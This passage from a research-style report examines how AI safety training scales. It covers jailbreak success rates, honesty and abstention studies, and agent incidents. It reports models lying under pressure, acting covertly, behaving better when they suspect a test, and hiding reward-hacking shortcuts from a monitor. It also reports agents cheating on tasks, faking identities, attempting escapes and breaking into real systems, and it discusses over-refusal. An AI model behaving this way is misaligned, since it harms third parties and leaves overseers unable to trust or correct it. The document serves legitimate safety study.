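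Safety training clearly helped against revised requests and slightly against templates, but the gradient attack became almost twice as successful. The training used adversarial prompts in natural language, which rarely resemble the unusual text that the gradient attack produces. This may explain why the protection did not carry over, but not why the model became more vulnerable to this attack.

The benefits also varied by subject. Under the template attack, the safety-trained model took considerably more compute to break on harassment than the original model did. On cybercrime and illegal activities, the attacker gained more harmful answers per unit of compute from the safety-trained model than from the original. The compute needed to reach 50% differed by a factor of about five between the safety-trained model's best and worst categories, so an attacker interested in cybercrime would need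 much less compute than the average suggests.

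## How honesty responds to more training

Honesty doesn't improve as dependably as refusal when developers add training. A refusal example suits almost any model, but an honest answer depends on what the particular model knows, so an example that is honest for one model can teach another to guess. "Honesty" also covers at least four behaviours: stating truths (strictly, truthfulness), admitting ignorance, not lying under pressure, and reporting one's own misconduct. Researchers have measured truthfulness at several amounts of training. For the other three, most of the evidence comes from comparing a model before and after training, which shows whether training helped but not where its returns flatten.

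### How true facts can make a model less truthful

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that fine-tuning a model on true facts it didn't already know could make it less truthful. They asked PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, a large set of short factual questions, such as where a town is or who founded an organisation. They gave the model 170 attempts at each question and labelled the fact unknown if none was right, which happened for 36% of the facts.

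They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size, varying the share of unknown facts and the length of training. The test questions concerned other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. When the researchers stopped training at the best score on held-out questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, removing the unknown facts from the data barely changed accuracy. After 50 passes, when the model had memorised every training answer, accuracy was lower for datasets with a larger share of unknown facts.

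Early stopping works because the model learns unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, it reproduced most of the known training answers but few of the unknown ones. A simple formula explained 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k and u are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the whole dataset. If half of the data is unknown, learning all of that half lowers the predicted accuracy by about four points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. On types of question that were absent from the training data, unknown facts also did harm, though the coefficient was smaller (−3.0).

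The kind of fact mattered even more when the dataset contained only one kind. The last two columns show accuracy on facts the original model had always recalled.

| Facts in the training data | All questions, best stop (%) | All questions, 50 passes (%) | Always-recalled facts, best stop (%) | Always-recalled facts, 50 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recalled | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
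| Sometimes recalled | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Rarely recalled | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 training passes over facts it didn't know, the model got barely half of the facts it had known best right. The best training examples were facts it recalled unreliably, which fits the finding in *DataRx* that adding more examples of what a model already does improves it little.

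A developer whose model doesn't recognise a dangerous sedative could add facts about the drug to the fine-tuning data, but training long enough for the model to learn them could make its other answers worse. Giving the model those facts when a user asks about the drug would avoid that risk.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only short answers from one model, now several generations old. But *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) supports the general result. Fine-tuning on facts about new individuals quickly damaged what a model had learned about others in pretraining, and mixing the old facts back into the data only partly helped. One possible cause, described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is that newly learned answers become more probable even where they are irrelevant.

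### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give OpenAI's account of why models state falsehoods instead of admitting ignorance. A base model that fits its pretraining data well will produce some false statements even if all of the data is true, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. Kalai et al. prove that the model makes false statements at least about twice as often as it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. It follows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

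Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but most tests discourage it. They award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, and abstaining earns zero, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer cost c points, a guess would earn p − c(1 − p), which is positive only when

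p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 3, a model does best by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, since a few extra tests for false statements can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't predict how quickly abstention should improve with training.

### What abstention training costs

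Abstention training teaches a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early version, first had the model answer every training question. The researchers then added "I am sure" to the examples it had got right and "I am unsure" to the rest. After training, LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters were more accurate on the questions they answered.

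That measure can reward a model for declining to answer, because a model that answers one easy question correctly and declines 99 others scores 100%. The researchers also reported average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On familiar subjects from a test of academic knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 68.9 after R-Tuning, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. But on unfamiliar topics in another test, the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower after R-Tuning (74.6) than after ordinary fine-tuning (78.1).

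Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, built the cost of silence into their score:

honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness).

Prudence is the share of questions the model declines out of those it could not answer correctly either before or after training. Over-conservativeness is the share it now declines out of those it used to answer correctly, so it resembles over-refusal. A model that always or never says "I don't know" scores 50% on honesty. The researchers trained Llama 2 chat models on 8,000 trivia questions. In some versions they replaced the answers to questions the model didn't know with an apology, and in others they added a level of confidence. Honesty rose markedly with little loss of helpfulness, whereas telling the model in the prompt that it could say "I don't know" was not enough.

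*R-Tuning* used a single pass through its data, and Yang and colleagues used a fixed number of questions, so neither paper's main experiments show how honesty changes with more training. Both papers report that abstention carries over to new kinds of question, but *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) found that supervised fine-tuning for honesty often generalised poorly.

Gekhman and colleagues report results at two lengths of training, which is the closest we have to a curve. In the dataset where half the facts were unknown to the model, they replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". The table converts their results into outcomes per 100 test questions.

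| Training answers for unknown facts | Length of training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Best stop | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| True answers | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0.0 |
| "I don't know" | Best stop | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At the best stopping point, the new labels prevented about 35 wrong answers and lost about seven right ones. Continuing to 50 passes prevented only 1.2 more wrong answers and lost 1.9 more right ones. The extra training is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

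The figures also illustrate Kalai and colleagues' point about scoring. A test that counts only right answers would rank the guessing model above the abstaining one, by 43.0 to 36.3, even though the guessing model gives two and a half times as many wrong answers.

Newer models still have this problem. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist, where the only correct response is to say so. Models responded to these much as they did to rare real concepts, where false answers are most common.

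### Lying under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy, because a model can say something false without lying and can lie about a fact it would state correctly if simply asked. The paper defines a model's belief as its consistent answer to neutral questions. For example, the researchers ask a model several times, in neutral terms, whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They then use another prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate the figure. Accuracy is whether the model's belief matches the truth, and honesty is whether its statement under pressure matches its belief.

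The benchmark has 1,500 of these cases, and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds they fall into. For example, the model may be asked to invent statistics, continue a draft that already contains a falsehood, or stand by a false claim it made earlier.

Among the ten models in the main results, the share of cases in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Newer models have since replaced all ten. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of cases with a lie, so evasive answers raise it. No model openly stated its belief in more than 46% of cases, so Claude's score of about 73% includes many cases where it avoided the question or had no consistent belief.

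Ren and colleagues also compared honesty with training compute across 27 models. Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This doesn't show how honesty responds to more honesty training, because the compute was used to train the whole model and each developer trained its models differently. Small models also give inconsistent answers more often, and the test never counts those cases as lies, so part of the apparent decline could come from larger models having more beliefs to contradict. It is safer to conclude only that more knowledgeable models aren't necessarily more honest. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate than Qwen-2.5-7B (64% to 50%) but less honest (56% to 60%).

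Canale's truthfulness exponent describes how the effort needed to correct false answers changes as models grow, so it can't predict the effort needed to stop a model lying.

Ren and colleagues tried two ways to improve honesty in Llama 2 models from 2023. One added an instruction to be honest, and the other trained a small set of extra weights to shift the model's internal representations towards those it has when told to be honest.

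| Model | Gain from an instruction (points) | Gain from training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.8 | 13.1 |

Training did better than adding a sentence to the prompt on only one of the two models, and neither method came close to eliminating lies. The paper reports only one result for each combination of model and method, so it doesn't show whether more training would have helped. The automatic scoring agreed with manual labels only 86.4% of the time in a sample of 150, so differences of a few points between models or methods are weak evidence.

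### Training against covert actions

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports far larger reductions in a related behaviour, covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of written principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to refuse and alert a person if it can't comply. Different researchers created the training tasks and the 26 tests, which cover more than 180 environments.

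| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13 | 0.4 | 33-fold |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7 | 0.3 | 29-fold |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4 | 14.2 | 2.2-fold |

The realistic chats resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, where a model might claim to have fixed some code when it hasn't. OpenAI warns that the last row was measured differently and isn't directly comparable with the others. About one in seven of these chats still involved deception after training that had nearly eliminated covert actions elsewhere.

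One possible reason is that the trained models more often recognised that they were being tested. To measure the effect of this awareness, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed thoughts about being tested and decreased when they added such thoughts.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the results. Suppose a model acts covertly in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 40% of evaluation cases, the measured rate is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.4%. If training raises that share to 90% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 2.9%. This would look like a fourfold improvement, but users would see no benefit because the model would still act covertly in 20% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test.

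OpenAI doesn't say how much of its reduction came from test awareness. This awareness also rose during ordinary reinforcement learning, so developers can't avoid the problem by leaving out this kind of safety training. It persists in newer models. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness the organisation had observed by May 2026.

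The announcement gives rates of covert actions only before and after training. Intermediate results would be hard to interpret anyway, because a fall in covert actions could mean that the model had stopped scheming or had learned to hide it better.

### Rewarding confessions

Another approach is to reward the model for reporting its misconduct and leave reducing that misconduct to other training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them and notes any uncertainty. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

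In one example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't reliably count the words, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. In its confession, the model admitted that it hadn't met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. If this is a share of all answers, as OpenAI's wording suggests, the model failed to confess a larger share of its violations. For example, if it broke instructions in half of its answers, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of the violations. OpenAI attributes most of the missed cases to confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake, and training for candour can't correct that.

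OpenAI also tracked confessions through one training run, which provides the nearest thing to a direct measure of how this behaviour changes with the amount of training. The researchers deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool to score both the main answers and the confessions. The main answers scored higher with the weak judge as training went on, but a stronger judge found that their accuracy fell, which is the usual pattern of over-optimisation. The confessions became more honest, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure to comply.

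OpenAI's explanation is that describing what happened is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince a judge. This may not hold for a more capable model or after much longer training. The experiments used relatively little data and compute, and OpenAI has not yet shown that confessions stay honest at a larger scale. Confessions only reveal misconduct, so the developer still has to prevent it.

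### Google's accidental experiment

Training can make a model less likely to admit misconduct if admitting it lowers the reward. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a solution that earns the reward without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

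Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The 61% refers to how often terms associated with shortcuts appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

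If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, the changes look like this:

| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Frequency of shortcut terms (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

Misconduct increased by about a quarter, but a developer who counted only the terms would conclude that it had fallen by more than half. Shortcuts that the model didn't mention became about four times as common. The terms also became much rarer than the shortcuts the model still mentioned, perhaps because it discussed each shortcut more briefly or in different words.

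The model could avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts and the reward they earned, or it could keep taking them and stop mentioning them. Suppose a shortcut earns one extra point and detection subtracts four. Taking the shortcut then raises the expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 25%. If the model mentions every shortcut, detection is certain and honest work earns more. If silence lowers the chance of detection to 10%, a shortcut gains 0.6 points on average, so further training encourages both the shortcut and the silence. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues more generally that more training can reduce safety when an imperfect monitor supplies the penalty.

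Google's run was worse than ordinary diminishing returns because training also made the model's failures harder to measure. When safety training only saturates, the developer wastes money but still knows roughly how often the model fails. After a run like Google's, the developer would be more confident in a model that misbehaved more often, and would learn less about the next problem from reading its reasoning. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI likewise urges developers to avoid training that makes reasoning less informative, because its own work on covert actions depended on reading the model's reasoning.

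The confession experiment had the opposite result under a judge that was also easy to fool, probably because it rewarded admissions. But the two runs used different models and tasks, and neither directly compared the two kinds of reward. A better test would train copies of one model on the same tasks, penalising admissions in one copy, rewarding them in another and ignoring them in a third. It would also need a count of shortcuts that doesn't depend on anything the model writes about itself. Google had such a count, based on features of the solutions, and without it the run would have looked like a success.

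## Where frontier models stand on refusal tests and in agent tasks

Leading language models now refuse most plainly harmful requests, and their scores on refusal tests change little from one generation to the next. They are less dependable as agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and using websites. In 2026, models from several developers broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Developers may have trained models too little on how to act as agents, or such conduct may respond less to the training that worked for refusals. The limited evidence suggests that refusal training carries over poorly to agent tasks, but that training directly on agent tasks works.

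### Harmful and harmless requests

Developers usually publish a new model's safety results in a system card. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests about as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 rarely gave harmful answers to single requests, and its over-refusal rate was among the lowest of any recent model. In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two closely related models, Anthropic likewise reports very little over-refusal and no general change on harmful requests, although some responses to users discussing suicide or self-harm had worsened. A new system prompt in the chat app largely fixed that without retraining.

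Some trade-offs remain between refusing harmful requests and helping with benign ones. When Anthropic tested a coding agent on cybersecurity requests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused benign requests more often.

Frontier models score close to the maximum on plain refusal tests, so developers have added harder tests and kept the old ones. Anthropic's card for an earlier Claude model already covered ambiguous requests, longer conversations and malicious use of agents. The Sonnet 5 card includes a new benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

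Outside testers also use attacks instead of plain requests. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded in 1.4% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 71 to succeed against Astra and 18 against Neon. These tests therefore still distinguish between models that might look identical on plain requests.

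A product can over-refuse even when the model inside it rarely does, because separate filters can also cause refusals. More safety fine-tuning of the model would not remove those. Anthropic released Fable 5 with such filters for dangerous subjects, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside testers ran it on a test of long agent tasks, it refused about 35% of them. The system had flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Anthropic reduced these false alarms in Fable 5.1 but chose to keep blocking some harmless uses because the model's cyber abilities had grown.

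### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat when nobody has asked for anything harmful. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

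| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The difference between the two Gemini models is much too large to be chance, and it shows that models from the same developer can behave very differently. The order of the top models is less certain. If each of the 25 scenarios was run five times, for a total of 125 runs, Astra's 0.8% would be a single run and its 95% interval would extend above 4%. Extra variants would narrow that interval, but runs of the same scenario are not fully independent.

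A low score also needs a measure of usefulness beside it, since an agent that gave up on every task would never cheat.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found more cheating by earlier OpenAI models in a different setting, hacking exercises with explicit limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports the results of 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Each figure has a margin of error of about ±3 percentage points, so there is no clear trend. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, perhaps because some had misunderstood the rules.

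Good conduct on ordinary tasks may not extend to security work. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, and created fake identities to deceive developers. Gray Swan tested a later version, GPT-6.2, on different tasks. OpenAI may have improved the model between versions, or the tests may measure different things.

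### When security tests reached real systems

Security testers often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models doing these exercises gained access to real systems. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

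| Model | What happened | How the model described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system | A copy of the internet, until it realised its mistake and stopped |
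| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system and read personal information | Part of the exercise |

The last model had tried eight times to abandon its task, but another fault kept it from stopping. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of the incidents. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity.

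Anthropic identified recklessness as a recurring problem, along with biased reasoning that explained away evidence of real-world harm. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when researchers showed them the evidence from the model's incident without the preceding context. This suggests the model could interpret the evidence correctly but failed to do so while pursuing the task.

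Opus 4.7's problem was different. Anthropic replayed its decisions with extra information and measured how often it still engaged with the real company's system.

| Information added | Engaged with the real system (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| A record showing that the business was real | 67 |
| A notice that the system did not permit access | 23 |
| A direct instruction that access was prohibited | 0 |

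Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already had that information. It was missing the information that it did not have permission. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented this incident without more training, though a dependable agent would have checked whether it had permission.

AISI also had an incident in July, after deliberately giving models internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

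*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Results for other developers' models were similar but less pronounced.

The incidents at other companies had various causes. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who distinguishes between OpenAI's agents, which found a way out of containment, and the Meta and Anthropic models, which testers had accidentally connected to the internet. The number of incidents per developer would therefore depend on how well tests were secured and monitored, as well as on how the models behaved.

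### Whether newer models behave better

In its October report, AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in replays but more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement.

Anthropic's September assessment compared eight models on two kinds of simulated task. One was a capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution, and the other was technical work that the model could not finish without probing or crossing the limits of its computing environment. Both make breaking the rules unusually tempting, so the rates of misconduct do not apply to everyday use.

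| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise (%) | Attempted to escape its environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But in the exercise, they took harmful actions somewhat more often than Opus 4.6 or 4.7, so the improvement there is mostly a recovery from one unusually bad model. The fall in escape attempts is more convincing because it extends across several generations of models.

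Models' awareness of being tested could make these results better or worse. It reduced covert actions in OpenAI's models, but a model that believes the people it meets are simulated may treat an attack as harmless. In Anthropic's exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to cause harm when they reached it. This suggests that awareness doesn't fully explain the improvement, but what a model writes about a test may not reveal everything that affects its behaviour.

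### Too little training or the wrong kind

Mythos 5 handled harmful requests in conversation about as well as earlier models, but it did the worst of Anthropic's models in the capture-the-flag exercise. Refusal training evidently did not prepare it for the exercise. Refusal examples teach a model to decline harmful requests, but in these incidents the user had asked for a permitted exercise and the model chose harmful means of completing it.

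Training on agent tasks had more effect. Anthropic built some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on safety tests, though within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers removing the tasks a mistake.

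A later experiment started from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and compared the released model with a version trained on more of these tasks. A model graded the severity of biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

| Version | Average score | Reduction in excess over the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 5.2 | |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 | 26% |
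| With more tasks that teach limits | 2.8 | 57% |

This is the most direct evidence that agent conduct had been undertrained, because both versions came from the same checkpoint. The extra training roughly doubled the improvement. But the score measures reasoning, so harmful actions may not have fallen by the same proportion.

Another comparison suggests that training can also make models behave worse. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged cheating, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The altered model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. A developer could therefore add good safety examples and see little improvement if other training tasks still rewarded cheating.

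Anthropic's results during reinforcement learning come closer to a dose-response curve. Again, lower scores mean less biased reasoning.

| Model | Early in training | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

For Opus 5, nearly all the improvement came before the middle measurement. At least half of the individual results had already reached the best possible score, so the later slowdown may reflect the test's upper limit rather than diminishing returns. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning during these runs and attributes the improvement to other changes in training, so agent conduct can apparently improve without training aimed at each separate failure.

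These results weaken the idea that agent conduct is inherently resistant to training, but some failures may still be harder to train away. Opus 5 had a low biased-reasoning score and still took severely harmful actions in 31% of the exercises. Fixing the remaining failures may require training on different tasks, or the failures may partly reflect unrealistic simulations.

The comparison with refusals is also uneven because an agent has many more chances to fail. If the probability of a harmful action is q at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in T steps is

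1 − (1 − q)^T.

A chat model with a violation rate of 0.01% would look almost perfect, but an agent with the same rate at each step would cause harm in about 18% of 2,000-step runs (q = 0.01%, T = 2,000) if the steps were independent. Real steps are not independent, since one bad assumption can affect hundreds of later actions. Even so, part of the gap between refusal scores and agent scores could come from task length.

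### What training amounts would reveal

Comparing successive models cannot establish the marginal return on safety training unless the developer also publishes how much training each model received. Suppose a new model's violation rate falls from 1.0% to 0.5% and its cheating rate from 12% to 11%. The return per example could be higher for refusal training or for training against cheating, depending on how many examples the developer used for each, even though the violation rate halved and the cheating rate barely moved.

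| Examples added | Fall in violations per 1,000 refusal examples (points) | Fall in cheating per 1,000 agent tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 refusals and 1,000 agent tasks | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 refusals and 100,000 agent tasks | 0.5 | 0.01 |

In the first case, each agent task reduced the measured rate 200 times as much as each refusal example, but in the second, each refusal example reduced it 50 times as much as each agent task. Agent tasks can also take far more compute than short answers, so a developer would need to report compute as well as the number of examples.

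The same problem affects results that don't change. AISI measured similar cheating rates for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Extra safety training may have stopped working, OpenAI may have added little of it, or new safety training may have offset the effect of training tasks that rewarded cheating. Astra's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash also doesn't show that OpenAI used more safety training than Google, because the models differ in their pretraining and in the other tasks they were trained on.

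Publishing the total amount of training would still not separate some of these explanations. Anthropic removed exploitable training tasks while it expanded the tasks that teach limits, and either change could have improved its newer models. To separate their effects, a developer would have to start from the same checkpoint, vary one change at a time at several amounts of training, and report both completed work and misconduct.

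## What the next reduction in harm costs and when to stop

Each further cut in a violation rate usually costs more than the one before, so a developer has to decide where the next dollar will prevent the most harm and when to stop spending. The developer can use a simple rule to make both decisions if it can estimate how often each failure happens, how much damage it does and how fast training reduces it. But these estimates are rough, and later fine-tuning can undo much of the improvement.

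### The cost of one percentage point

Suppose that a model has a violation rate of 10% after 1,000 safety examples, and that the rate halves each time the developer quadruples the data. The numbers are invented. After n examples, the violation rate is

V(n) = 10% × (n/1,000)^(−1/2).

| Safety examples | Violation rate (%) | Examples added | Points removed | Examples per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
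| 1,000 | 10 | | | |
| 4,000 | 5 | 3,000 | 5 | 600 |
| 16,000 | 2.5 | 12,000 | 2.5 | 4,800 |
| 64,000 | 1.25 | 48,000 | 1.25 | 38,400 |

The cost per point rises eightfold with each halving, because the developer buys four times as many examples and removes half as many points.

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) provide a measured curve to compare with this. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus between 50 and 1,000 random examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety data. The table shows the average attack success rates and, calculated from them, the number of added safety examples per percentage-point reduction.

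| Safety examples | Attack success rate (%) | Examples per point since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 58 | |
| 50 | 50.7 | 7 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 4 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 8 |
| 350 | 10.5 | 26 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 316 |

Lowering the attack success rate by one percentage point cost about 70 times as much at the last step as at the cheapest steps. The cost at the last step is very uncertain because the margins of error at 500 and 1,000 examples overlap. Choosing refusals evenly from every harm category helped most when there were few examples. It lowered the attack success rate from 27.4% to 20.4% at 150 examples, but only from 7.1% to 6.3% at 1,000.

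### Dividing a budget between harms

Let F_i(x_i) be the number of harmful answers of type i that a model gives in a year after the developer spends x_i dollars on reducing them, and let s_i be the damage each one does, in dollars. The total harm is the sum of s_i·F_i. If the next dollar would prevent more harm on one type than on another, the developer can reduce the total by moving a dollar between them. This stops working only when

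s₁ × (−F₁′) = s₂ × (−F₂′) = …,

where −F′ is the number of harmful answers that the next dollar prevents. A type whose first dollar prevents less harm than this common value gets no money. Putting a price on harm is crude, but a developer who declines to do it still makes the same trade-off when setting a budget.

A hypothetical chatbot shows how a rare harm can deserve more money even though training reduces it slowly. The chatbot insults users 50,000 times a year, doing $5 of damage each time, and recommends dangerous drugs 3,000 times a year, doing $500 of damage each time. Spending x thousand dollars on either problem reduces these numbers to

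- insults: 50,000e^(−x/50)
- drug recommendations: 3,000e^(−x/500)

Halving the insults costs about $35,000, and halving the drug recommendations costs about $347,000. The first $1,000 prevents roughly $5,000 of harm if spent on insults and $3,000 if spent on drug recommendations, so insults come first. After the developer has spent about $26,000 on insults, the two returns are equal, and most of the remaining money should go to reducing drug recommendations. The table compares three ways to divide $500,000.

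| Aim | Spent on insults | Spent on drug advice | Insults left | Drug recommendations left | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest harmful answers | $278,000 | $222,000 | 192 | 1,924 | $963,000 |
| Equal spending | $250,000 | $250,000 | 337 | 1,820 | $911,000 |
| Equal marginal returns | $69,000 | $431,000 | 12,662 | 1,266 | $696,000 |

The last row has the least harm but more than six times as many harmful answers as the first. A developer who followed the rule and then published a single overall violation rate would look worse than a competitor who had spent the money on reducing insults.

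### When to stop

If the budget isn't fixed, the developer should stop when the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm. For the chatbot, this happens after spending about $80,000 to reduce harm from insults and $549,000 to reduce harm from drug recommendations.

Over-refusal brings the stopping point forward. If R is the number of harmless requests the model refuses in a year and c is the cost of each refusal, the developer should stop when

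s × (−F′) = 1 + c × R′,

where R′ is the number of extra needless refusals that the next dollar causes.

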